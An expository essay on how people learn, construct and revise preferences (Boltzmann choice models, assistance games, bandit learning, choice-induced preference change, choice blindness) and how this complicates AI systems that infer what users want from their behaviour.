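# How People Form and Revise Their Preferences, and What This Means for AI That Learns to Assist Them

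## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

An AI system that helps someone has to act on what that person wants, but people rarely say in full what they want. Researchers in assistive AI therefore try to infer it from behaviour, such as the films someone watches, the route they drive, or which of two chatbot answers they pick. Every such method assumes something about how wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people know what they like, keep liking it, and sometimes choose something else by mistake. Experiments in psychology, economics and neuroscience suggest instead that people find out what they like by trying things, come to like some things more because they chose them, and work out some preferences only when someone asks.

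*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. The more often the person chooses a layout, the more strongly the robot infers that they like it. But suppose the person moved in last week and is still experimenting. The desk faces the window on Monday and the wall on Tuesday, and the person doesn't yet know which is better. A robot that treats each layout as a settled preference will learn the wrong thing. It will also miss a chance to help, since the best layout, perhaps one that is easier on the person's back, may be one they would never have tried alone.

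A preference is a person's ranking of options, or how strongly they favour one over another. In decision theory, as *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) describes it, someone prefers A to B if they want A more than B, and is indifferent if they want both equally. If the ranking is consistent and covers every pair of options, numbers can represent it, with higher numbers for preferred options. AI researchers usually work with the numbers directly, using a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is for the person.

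Economists have often treated "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, so that preferring A to B just means choosing A whenever both are available. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this and take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. If preference is only behaviour, the newcomer prefers whatever desk layout they set up this morning, and it makes no sense to ask whether they got it wrong. People can discover what they like only if liking something is different from choosing it.

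A human model is an assumed rule for how a person's preferences and beliefs produce their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this rule in reverse to infer a person's reward function from their observed behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function, because one that scores every outcome the same makes any choice look optimal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's point that even an observer who favours simple explanations cannot rule out that a person is trying to get what they least want. The human model has to exclude such explanations before any behaviour is observed.

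### The Boltzmann model and what it can recover

Since nobody always picks the best option, a usable human model has to leave room for error. The one that dominates machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options exponentially more likely:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, r(b))}$$

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, the sum is over all available options, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. When a choice has later consequences, its long-run value replaces r(a).

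If one desk layout is worth 1 to the person and another is worth 0, the formula with β = 1 gives 2.72/3.72, so the person picks the better layout 73% of the time. With β = 3 it gives 20.1/21.1, or about 95%. At β = 0 the person picks each layout half the time, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 100%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same percentages as 1 and 0. Adding a third layout, also worth 0, lowers the best one's share at β = 1 to 58%, but the person still picks it 2.72 times as often as either of the others.

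Several arguments lead to this formula. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, take it as a common case of the Luce choice rule, a model long used in psychology and econometrics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for "good enough". Of all the choice patterns that reach a given average reward, the Boltzmann pattern adds the fewest assumptions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from the stable ratio in the three-layout example. With three or more options, the formula is the only one that always makes better options likelier and makes the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their values, whatever else is on offer. Pitis means this as a standard for designing agents, though, and describes a case where it goes wrong. Given ten paraphrases of one answer and one different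 answer, all equally good, the formula puts 91% of the choices on the paraphrases together.

To infer rewards, an observer, meaning an AI system that only watches, turns the formula round:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the person sets up layout A on 73 days out of 100 and layout B on the other 27. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so an observer that assumes β = 1 concludes that A is better by about 1. An observer that assumes β = 3 concludes from the same data that A is better by about a third.

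| How often the person picks A | Reward gap if β = 0.5 | Reward gap if β = 1 | Reward gap if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.98 |

Observers who see a person choose A more often will agree that the person prefers it, whatever β they assume, but those who assume different values will disagree about how strongly. An assistant needs to know the strength of the preference whenever helping has a downside. Suppose switching to layout A for good would take the person effort equivalent to losing half a unit of reward. Given the 73% figure, the switch is worthwhile if β = 1 but not if β = 3.

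Watching a person for longer does not separate β from the scale of the rewards, because choices determine only the product of the two, as Pitis points out. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. To estimate β, an observer needs some case where it already knows the rewards, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and the common version of the model sets β to 1.

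Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the two-layout case, a single slip has a probability of 27% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and about one in 22,000 at β = 10. An observer that assumes such a high β will sooner reject the true rewards than conclude that the person slipped.

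### The assistance game

An assistant needs more than knowledge of a person's reward function to help that person. If a robot learned from someone's mornings that coffee is rewarding, and adopted that reward as its own, it would get itself a coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that the robot should aim to maximize the person's reward, which it does not know at the start. They formalized this as a cooperative game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

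The game has two players, the person and the assistant. It opens with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ (theta), which fixes the reward function for the whole game. The person sees θ, but the assistant starts out knowing only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, and each takes an action and sees what the other did. They share the same reward. In the 2016 version the two act simultaneously, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) the person moves first and the assistant responds. A solution is a pair of strategies that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

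Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the person does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. In total, making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 of each, which is always worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about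 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55).

Teaching of this kind can make a robot's help much more effective. Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which a robot had to work out which of four recipes a person was cooking. With β = 5, the pair finished the right dish 97% of the time when the person chose actions with the robot's inferences in mind and the robot interpreted them that way. They finished the right dish only 46% of the time when the person cooked without considering the robot's inferences and the robot assumed this.

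All of this depends on the person knowing θ. Someone who could not tell 0.49 from 0.3 would not know which signal to send. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the game into three steps, and in the second, the user "observes their reward function". The newcomer at the desk cannot do this because they have never sat at some of the layouts.

Later work has studied much larger assistance games in which the assistant still infers what a person wants from what they do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The player sees the goal house from the start, and the assistant must infer it from the player's actions. A simulated player placed or broke 158 blocks with the assistant's help and 200 without it, and real players also needed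 significantly fewer actions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove guarantees for repeated play, again between an informed human and an assistant that sees only what the human does.

### Three assumptions about the person

The standard model describes a person who knows their preferences, whose preferences stay fixed, and whose errors are independent noise. According to Chan and colleagues, this assumption of noisily optimal behaviour with stationary preferences is central to preference learning. It came from robotics problems but is now used beyond them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that alignment techniques in practice still model people with a single static reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which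 fits a reward function to people's comparisons of a language model's answers and then uses it to train the model, also makes the noise assumption. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the method typically keeps β constant, which treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform random error. But a bias such as anchoring pushes many judgements the same way.

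The independence assumption controls how fast an observer becomes certain. Suppose an observer assumes β = 1 and starts out thinking that "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1" are equally likely. After seeing the person choose A once, it is 73% sure that A is better. After three such choices it is 95% sure, and after ten, 99.995%. But if the person chose A all ten times because they once tried B on a bad afternoon, the observer has counted a single experience as ten independent pieces of evidence.

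Learning by experience violates the first and third assumptions, because people who are still trying things out choose based on what has happened to them so far, and one mistake leads to the next. Revision by choosing violates the second, because if picking a layout makes a person like it more, the choice that the observer uses to measure the preference also changes it. Construction at the moment of asking undermines the first assumption in another way, since the person may have had no ranking to know until the question came, and a differently worded question might have produced a different one.

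How much this matters depends on the task. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that preferences are the right target for alignment, grant that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption over short interactions. Someone reordering their usual groceries probably fits the standard model well enough. Cognitive scientists tend to be less comfortable with that model as a general account. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) describe human values as context-dependent and evolving, and warn that irrelevant alternatives and anchoring distort the feedback that developers use to train AI systems.

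### A changed preference and changed knowledge of a preference

Suppose a person keeps their desk facing the window for a month, then turns it to the wall and leaves it there. An observer can't tell from the move alone whether the person would have liked the wall better all along but had never tried it, or liked the window at first and then changed their taste.

Strohmaier and Messerli use a lottery to distinguish two kinds of preference change. Someone offered a choice of two tickets is indifferent between them until they learn that the left one has won, and then they want the left one. They wanted a winning ticket from the start, and only their information has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived preference change, and they call a change fundamental when the underlying want changes. The desk example is slightly different because the person lacked information about themselves,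 namely how much they would enjoy facing a wall, but it is still a derived change. In the terms of the assistance game, the person's beliefs about θ changed, whereas a fundamental change would be a change in θ itself.

The two stories have different implications for what a good assistant would have done. Suppose the wall was always worth 0.6 a day to this person and the window 0.4, but they wrongly expected little from the wall. Then they lost 0.2 each day they spent at the window, and a robot that coaxed them into trying the wall in the first week would have helped them. Now suppose the window was worth 0.6 and the wall 0.4 during that month, and the values swapped at the end of it. Then the window was the better choice that month, and if the same coaxing had led them to move early, they would have lost 0.2 a day for the rest of the month.

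When a preference changes through learning, the assistant has a fact to aim at, even though the person does not know it yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as treating the person's informed preferences as the target. They call it a partial solution, because after a change through drift or deliberate effort, the new preferences are no better informed than the old. Formal models can obscure the difference between learning and these other changes. In the work of Carroll and colleagues, for example, the "cognitive state" that sets the reward function includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The assistant cannot tell which kind of change took place just by seeing the person switch from window to wall, but it might be able to if it knows the person's history. Someone who had already spent years facing a wall, and disliked it, is very unlikely to have lacked information about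 what it was like.

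## How people learn the value of options by trying them

Someone who has never faced a wall at their desk can learn what it is like only by sitting there. One day is not enough, since a day can go badly for reasons unrelated to the desk. The person needs to learn the layout's expected value, meaning the average reward it would bring over many days. Psychologists use bandit problems, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", to study how people estimate such averages. In these problems, a person repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, sees a reward after each choice, and has to find out which arm has the highest average reward.

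In the textbook account, the person keeps a running estimate V for each option. After trying an option and getting a reward r, they compare the two. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome was better than expected. The person then moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person never learns, and at α = 1 they ignore all earlier outcomes and use only the latest one. The person can choose between options using the Boltzmann formula with V in place of the true reward, so they sometimes try an option other than their current favourite.

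Suppose someone rates each day at the desk out of ten and expects 5 from either layout. They learn with α = 0.5 and choose with β = 1.

| Day | Layout | Rating | Prediction error | Window estimate afterwards | Wall estimate afterwards | Chance of the wall next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Window | 9 | +4 | 7 | 5 | 12% |
| 2 | Window | 3 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | Wall | 1 | −4 | 5 | 3 | 12% |
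| 4 | Window | 7 | +2 | 6 | 3 | 5% |

The final window estimate of 6 is a weighted average. Half the weight falls on the latest window day, a quarter on the one before, an eighth on the first, and the remaining eighth on the original guess of 5.

Suppose the wall would average 7 in the long run, and day 3 went badly because of a headache. With a 5% chance of trying the wall each day, the person would take about three weeks on average to go back to it, even if the window estimate stayed at 6. A low estimate tends to last because only another try can correct it. *The road not taken* (2026) tested this in two nearly identical experiments, one where outcomes were gains or nothing and one where they were losses or nothing. Participants in both formed false impressions of the options, but the impressions persisted only in the experiment with losses, where people continued to think badly of the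 option they had met least often.

### Trying new options and returning to known ones

The four days in the table also fit a much simpler rule, win-stay-lose-shift, which is to keep an option after a good outcome and drop it after a bad one. The two rules predict different choices when a bad day follows several good ones. If day 5 at the window rates a 3, a person following win-stay-lose-shift moves to the wall. A value learner's estimate for the window falls only to 4.5, still above the wall's 3, so they have an 82% chance of staying at the window. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports that, in one dataset, win-stay-lose-shift was the best description of 0% of people. Plain value learning was the best description of only 1%, because of how people compare options.

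Random choice is a crude way to explore because the Boltzmann rule gives the wall the same 5% chance whether the person has tried it once or a hundred times. An alternative is to score each option by its estimate plus some multiple of the person's uncertainty about it. If the uncertainty is 1 point for the window and 3 for the wall, and the multiple is 1, the scores become 7 and 6 and the chance of the wall rises from 5% to 27%. Researchers call this "directed exploration" and call exploration through noise "random exploration". The noise can also depend on uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, the person draws a random guess for each option from the range they find plausible and picks the option with the highest guess, so their choices vary more when they know less.

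Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, separated directed from random exploration with a game now known as the Horizon Task. In the version that *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes, players choose between two slot machines whose payouts vary around hidden averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, then give the player either one free choice or six. After the dictated choices, the player has seen one machine once and the other three times in some games, and each machine twice in others. New information is useless to a player with one choice left, so if players choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, the increase counts as directed exploration.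 When players have seen both machines equally often, the same kind of increase in choosing the machine with the lower average counts as random exploration.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that people use both directed and random exploration and can control both. Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, similarly found in two experiments that a model combining the two predicted choices best. The two also seem to depend on different processes, because magnetic stimulation at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*. The finding about randomness makes it harder to infer people's values from their choices. If people choose more erratically when they still have time to use what they learn, then β depends on how many choices lie ahead, and some apparent mistakes are deliberate tests.

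Later evidence has weakened the case that people seek out uncertainty. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people three bandit tasks, including the Horizon Task, and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They again found more directed exploration in long games than in short ones. But while people avoided the less familiar machine in short games, in long games they stopped avoiding it and showed little or no attraction to it. In a task with four options whose payoffs drifted constantly, people avoided uncertain options in both sessions, even though seeking them out would have earned more points. This may be because keeping track of uncertainty is hard work, a hypothesis put forward in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*.

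People differ, but these tasks measure the differences poorly. Witte and colleagues scored consistency over the six weeks on a scale from 0, where the first session did not predict the second, to 1, where people kept their positions relative to one another. Measures of exploration strategy scored between 0.11 and 0.51, while a count of how often each person switched options scored between 0.56 and 0.69. People's directed exploration in one task also correlated only weakly with the same measure in another, at between 0.12 and 0.39. These results may be partly due to the study's own version of the Horizon Task, which had half the usual number of games and did not display past rewards.

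When Witte and colleagues pooled the three tasks, they did find one stable trait. How closely a person's choices followed their estimated values correlated at 0.78 between sessions. This trait, which is close to what β measures, also correlated at 0.37 with working memory, so a low β may partly reflect how well someone remembers past outcomes, as well as how much they care about the difference in value between options.

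### Biased learning or mere repetition

The update rule above gives good and bad surprises the same weight. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people do the same by estimating separate learning rates for the two. In their first experiment, 20 people chose repeatedly between two options and saw only the outcome of the one they chose. They learned more from outcomes that were better than expected. In the second, another 20 people also saw the outcome of the option they rejected, and they learned more from that outcome when it was worse than expected. In both cases people gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed their choice.

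If the person in the table had a learning rate of 0.5 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, the first day would still raise the estimate for the window to 7, but the second would lower it only to 6.2. The chance of trying the wall on day 3 would then be 23% instead of 50%. The bias also inflates the long-run estimate. An option that yields 10 half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 5 on average, but this person's estimate would hover around 7.1. The size of the bias varies widely between people. When Palminteri and colleagues split their first group in half by the size of the bias, the average in the upper half corresponded to learning about seven times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, compared with about 1.25 times in the lower half.

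A person who simply tends to repeat their choices would behave in much the same way. Biased learning makes people stay with an option because bad outcomes barely lower their opinion of it, while a habit of repeating makes them stay whatever they think of it. Palminteri and colleagues tested a model with a repetition term, and it fitted worse than biased learning, but that term counted only the most recent choice. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a model in which the habit builds up over several choices. They ran the same kind of task online with 143 people in each of the two feedback conditions. Models that ignored repetition or counted only the last choice showed the usual learning bias. When the model included gradual repetition, no significant bias remained in either condition.

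Sugawara and Katahira's simulations explain how this could happen. When they simulated people who had no learning bias but tended to repeat their choices, fitting a model with no repetition term produced a false learning bias. Fitting a model with only a repetition term also produced a false habit of repeating choices when the simulated people had only a learning bias. The researchers then reanalysed two datasets whose original analyses had reported biased learning, and confirmed the bias in one.

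A larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, covered nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding gradual repetition to the model reduced the estimated learning bias. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a recent meta-analysis that detected both the bias and gradual repetition in human learning. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* gives another reason to think the bias is real. Across four experiments, it appeared only when people chose freely, whether or not choosing required a movement. Probably both processes operate, and the early studies overestimated the bias. The size of each effect is harder to estimate because the two produce such similar choices that fitting a model can attribute part of one effect to the other.

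Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, gives repetition a much larger role. Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 people. In the main task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures. They avoided keys that had already proved wrong when there were few pictures, but mostly stopped doing so when there were six. In two datasets, when people made errors late in learning, they favoured the wrong key they had already pressed more often. A model that combined short-lived working memory with a habit of repeating earlier key presses, whether right or wrong, fitted the data better than one based on value learning.

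On its own, such a habit would never produce better-than-chance choices. But if working memory steers some choices towards the better option, the person chooses that option more often, the habit strengthens that choice, and the result looks like value learning. Researchers cannot distinguish this from value learning with most two-option tasks. Collins found the same pattern in a version with unreliable feedback, although only 34 people took part. Collins does not rule out that value learning also plays some part.

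A long run of window days could come from biased learning or from habit. If it comes from biased learning, the person overestimates how good the window is and would probably rate it too highly when asked. If it comes from habit, they may know that the wall is just as good. An observer would be wrong in both cases to treat the run as evidence of a strong preference, but asking the person would help only if the cause is habit.

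### Values that depend on the other options

People also seem to judge an outcome by what else was on offer. One model of this, range adaptation, rescales each reward so that the worst outcome available in a setting counts as 0 and the best as 1:

$$r_{\text{relative}} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Suppose someone's enjoyment of the food at one canteen is 10 for the curry and 8 for the soup, and at another is 5 for the sandwich and 2 for the salad. Relative to the other dish in the same canteen, the curry and the sandwich are both worth 1, and the soup and the salad are both worth 0. Someone who had learned only these relative values would choose correctly within each canteen, but if a third canteen offered the soup and the sandwich, they would take the sandwich and lose 3 points of enjoyment. Partial rescaling can cause the same mistake. If the person's estimate is a weighted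 average of the actual enjoyment and the relative value multiplied by 10, they will prefer the sandwich once the relative part has more than 23% of the weight.

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found that adapting to the range of rewards helped people learn but also gave them irrational preferences. Adaptation helps by making small differences easier to act on. With β = 1, a person facing two options 0.1 apart picks the better one just over 52% of the time, but if they stretch that gap to the full range from 0 to 1, they pick it 73% of the time. A moderate amount of adaptation may work best. In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans* (2015), people who adjusted their prediction errors to how variable the rewards were made better predictions, but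 beyond a point, more adjustment made their predictions worse.

A rival explanation is that people get an extra, internal reward for obtaining the best result available, without rescaling anything. In the dataset that ruled out win-stay-lose-shift, *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* estimated that this model best described 50% of people and range adaptation 39%, a margin too small to decide between them. Settings with three options could distinguish the two, because rescaling gives a middling option a middling value, while the rival model gives it no bonus. Bavard and Palminteri have used such a design with 50 people, but their data were not yet public, so the comparison of the two models for that design relied on simulations.

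Under both explanations, choices within one canteen show which dish the person likes better there but are a poor guide to what they will choose from a new menu. When choosing between the soup and the sandwich, the person in the example would pick the one they enjoy less. An observer who had accurately learned the person's relative values would predict this mistake, but would also recommend it if they treated those values as a measure of enjoyment.

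### Learning rules found by fitting neural networks

All of these models began as a researcher's guess about how people learn. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict each person's next choice from their past choices and rewards, which shows how much of the behaviour the hand-written rules miss. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, using data from 862 people who chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over time. For people not in the training data, the best conventional learning model predicted 60.6% of choices and a flexible network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

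They then relaxed the conventional model's assumptions one at a time. Letting the update be any function of the old estimate and the new reward raised accuracy only to 60.8%, so the shape of the update was not the problem. Letting it also depend on the values of the other options raised accuracy to 65.4%, which fits the evidence that people value options relative to one another. Adding a richer memory of past rewards and choices closed the rest of the gap.

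Memory of earlier rewards lets people respond to trends. Suppose someone expects 50 points from an option, learns with a learning rate of α = 0.5, and gets 80 and then 60. Their estimate ends at 62.5. If they got 40 and then 60 instead, it would end at 52.5. The standard rule therefore makes them more likely to stay with the option after rewards fall from 80 to 60 than after they rise from 40 to 60. Eckstein and colleagues found that people do the opposite, as if they expected an improvement to continue. People also stuck with one option for 6.9 choices in a row on average and sometimes went through all four options in turn, so their exploration was more organised than independent noise would produce.

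Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks small enough to inspect. Each unit holds one number that changes with every choice, much as V does. They fitted the networks to data from three human tasks, with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants. Networks with two to four units beat every conventional model that tracked as many numbers, although the best fit needed 5 to 20 units. In a task with three options, the outcome of a choice changed people's preferences for all three, whereas the standard rule changes only the estimate for the chosen option.

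Such flexible networks need a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues found that a network trained on one individual needed between 500 and 3,000 choices to beat the conventional models, but people in these experiments make 150 to 200. They therefore trained a large network on data from all the individuals, then trained a small network for each individual to imitate the large network's predictions. For a mouse in one task, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. A rule found this way for one person therefore depends a good deal on how other people behave.

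Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model write and refine short programs that predict choices. For people choosing among four options whose rewards drifted over time, the programs reduced to a simple rule. The latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value, as with a learning rate of α = 1, and the values of the other options move towards the recent average reward. Under this rule, a high reward now makes people repeat the choice, but high rewards further back make them more likely to switch, because those rewards have raised the value of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the choice data. They also found that after a long run on one option, a single different choice eliminated the tendency to repeat it, which is hard to explain as a habit that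 fades gradually.

The two methods sometimes disagree about how a reward affects the values of the options a person did not choose. In the four-option task that Ji-An and colleagues analysed, a reward sometimes lowered those values, but in the programs of Kasenberg and colleagues it raises them. Methods that predict choices well can therefore still give different accounts of how people learn.

### How far points resemble tastes

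In all the tasks that used points, people already knew they wanted more points and had to learn where to find them. Someone choosing between desk layouts has to learn how much they enjoy each one, with no score displayed. The reasons to explore still apply, but the detailed rules are less likely to carry over. Letting the latest reward replace the old estimate makes sense when payoffs drift from one choice to the next, but would be a poor way to learn a taste that stays much the same for years. People in a laboratory can also make 150 choices in one sitting, which is more than most people make about their desk in a lifetime.

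The little evidence comparing exploration in bandit tasks with exploration in daily life is discouraging. Witte and colleagues asked participants how much they seek out new experiences in daily life, and their answers were not significantly related to how they explored in the tasks. The tasks may measure how people handle a points game with limited memory more than how adventurous they are about food or furniture. Experiments in which people discover their own tastes are a more direct test.

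Enjoyment also differs from points in that expectations can alter it. A person who expects to dislike the wall may enjoy it less for that reason. Suppose their enjoyment depends 70% on the true value of the day and 30% on what they expected. If they expect a 3 and the true value is 7, the day feels like a 5.8, so the prediction error is 2.8 instead of 4. They still learn the true value eventually, but at 70% of the speed. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) examines how cues about what to expect can change the experience of pain and mental effort. If people also learn less from experiences that contradict the cue, their expectations may never settle on the true average, however often they repeat the experience.

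## How choosing an option changes how much people like it

Psychologists have long found that people's ratings of options change after they choose between them, even before they have tried what they chose. The rating of the chosen option tends to rise and the rating of the rejected one tends to fall, an effect called choice-induced preference change.

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment, called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items such as posters or snacks, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Researchers add the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's rating and call the total the "spreading of alternatives". If someone rates two posters 7 each, picks one, and later rates it 8 and the other 6, the spread is 2 points.

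Psychologists usually explain the spread with the theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who turns down a good poster feels uncomfortable because the choice conflicts with their liking for it, and they relieve the discomfort by liking the poster less. A rival theory, self-perception, holds that people work out their own tastes partly from what they have done, much as they would work out a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that they were in a rush or that it was on offer. The shopper concludes that they like it and buys it again.

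### How noisy ratings produce a spread

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) proved that Brehm's experiment will show spreading even if nobody's preferences change, as long as ratings and choices both partly reflect what people like and the ratings contain some error.

Suppose a person's rating of a snack is always one point above or one point below how much they truly like it, with equal chance. They rate snacks A and B 7 each, so their true liking for each is either 6 or 8. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. The person then chooses the snack they truly like more, or picks at random if they like both equally.

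| True liking of A | True liking of B | True liking of the chosen snack | True liking of the rejected snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average: 7** | **7** | **7.5** | **6.5** |

When the person rates the snacks again, the errors cancel out on average, so the chosen snack gets 7.5 and the rejected one 6.5. The experimenter records a spread of one point even though the person's tastes haven't changed. The choice only showed which rating of 7 was more likely to have been too low. If the person picked the better snack 80% of the time instead of always, the average spread would still be 0.6 points.

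This artefact also produces the finer patterns that dissonance theory predicts. Under that theory, easy choices should cause little spreading because they cause little discomfort. Rating error predicts the same thing because easy choices add almost no information. If someone rates one snack 9 and the other 3, anyone could guess which they will pick. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found clear spreading after hard choices and hardly any after easy ones. They also found, as dissonance theory predicts, that most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating when both items were attractive, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when both were unattractive.

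Experiments that measure only choices can also make fixed preferences look like changed ones. Chen and Risen discuss one in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, A and B, and then between B, the one they had rejected, and a third sticker, C. The children took B only 37% of the time, which the original researchers compared with 50%. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers, from best to worst, A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and B beats C in only one of those orders. If the three orders are equally common, children with fixed preferences would take B about a third of the time.

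### The spread that remains after correction

Chen and Risen ran two studies to measure the size of the artefact. In the first, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had initially ranked 7th and 9th. Half made the choice after the first ranking and half after the second, when it could no longer affect their rankings. The average spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before re-ranking and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, not a significant difference. In the second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose, and the averages were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = 0.06). So about 80% of the apparent effect in the first study, and about half in the second, occurred even when the choice came too late to cause it.

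Izuma and Murayama pooled four early results that corrected for the artefact and found an effect size (d) of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies had put it at 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a d of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence of publication bias. If spreads follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that about 61% of the time, someone who has just chosen shows more spreading than someone who has not. The effect therefore appears to be real, but about a third smaller than the uncorrected studies suggested.

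### Choices that people only thought they made

Researchers can also avoid the artefact by making the choice independent of what the person likes. Izuma and Murayama describe a "blind choice" experiment that Sharot and colleagues published in 2010. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters for two milliseconds, and participants learned afterwards which destination they had supposedly picked. They then rated that destination more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the choice. The evidence is not strong, since the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which detects change in only one direction.

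In a choice-blindness experiment, people express a preference and the experimenter then misleads them about what it was. Johansson and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. They asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, sometimes handed them the other face, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not object and gave reasons. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. Each person chose between the faces in 20 pairs and typed explanations for ten of their choices. For five of the ten, the screen showed the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 17% of cases, although three-quarters had mentioned a problem by the end of the session.

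Participants then rated every face by itself. When they had not explained their choice, they rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one. The gap was 0.91 when they had explained their real choice and 0.38 when they had explained the swapped one. So explaining the swapped choice weakened their original preference but did not reverse it on average. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gap was between 0.54 and 0.58 in all three cases. The false belief that they had chosen the swapped face may not have caused the weakening, because participants had also spent extra time looking at that face and thinking of reasons to like it.

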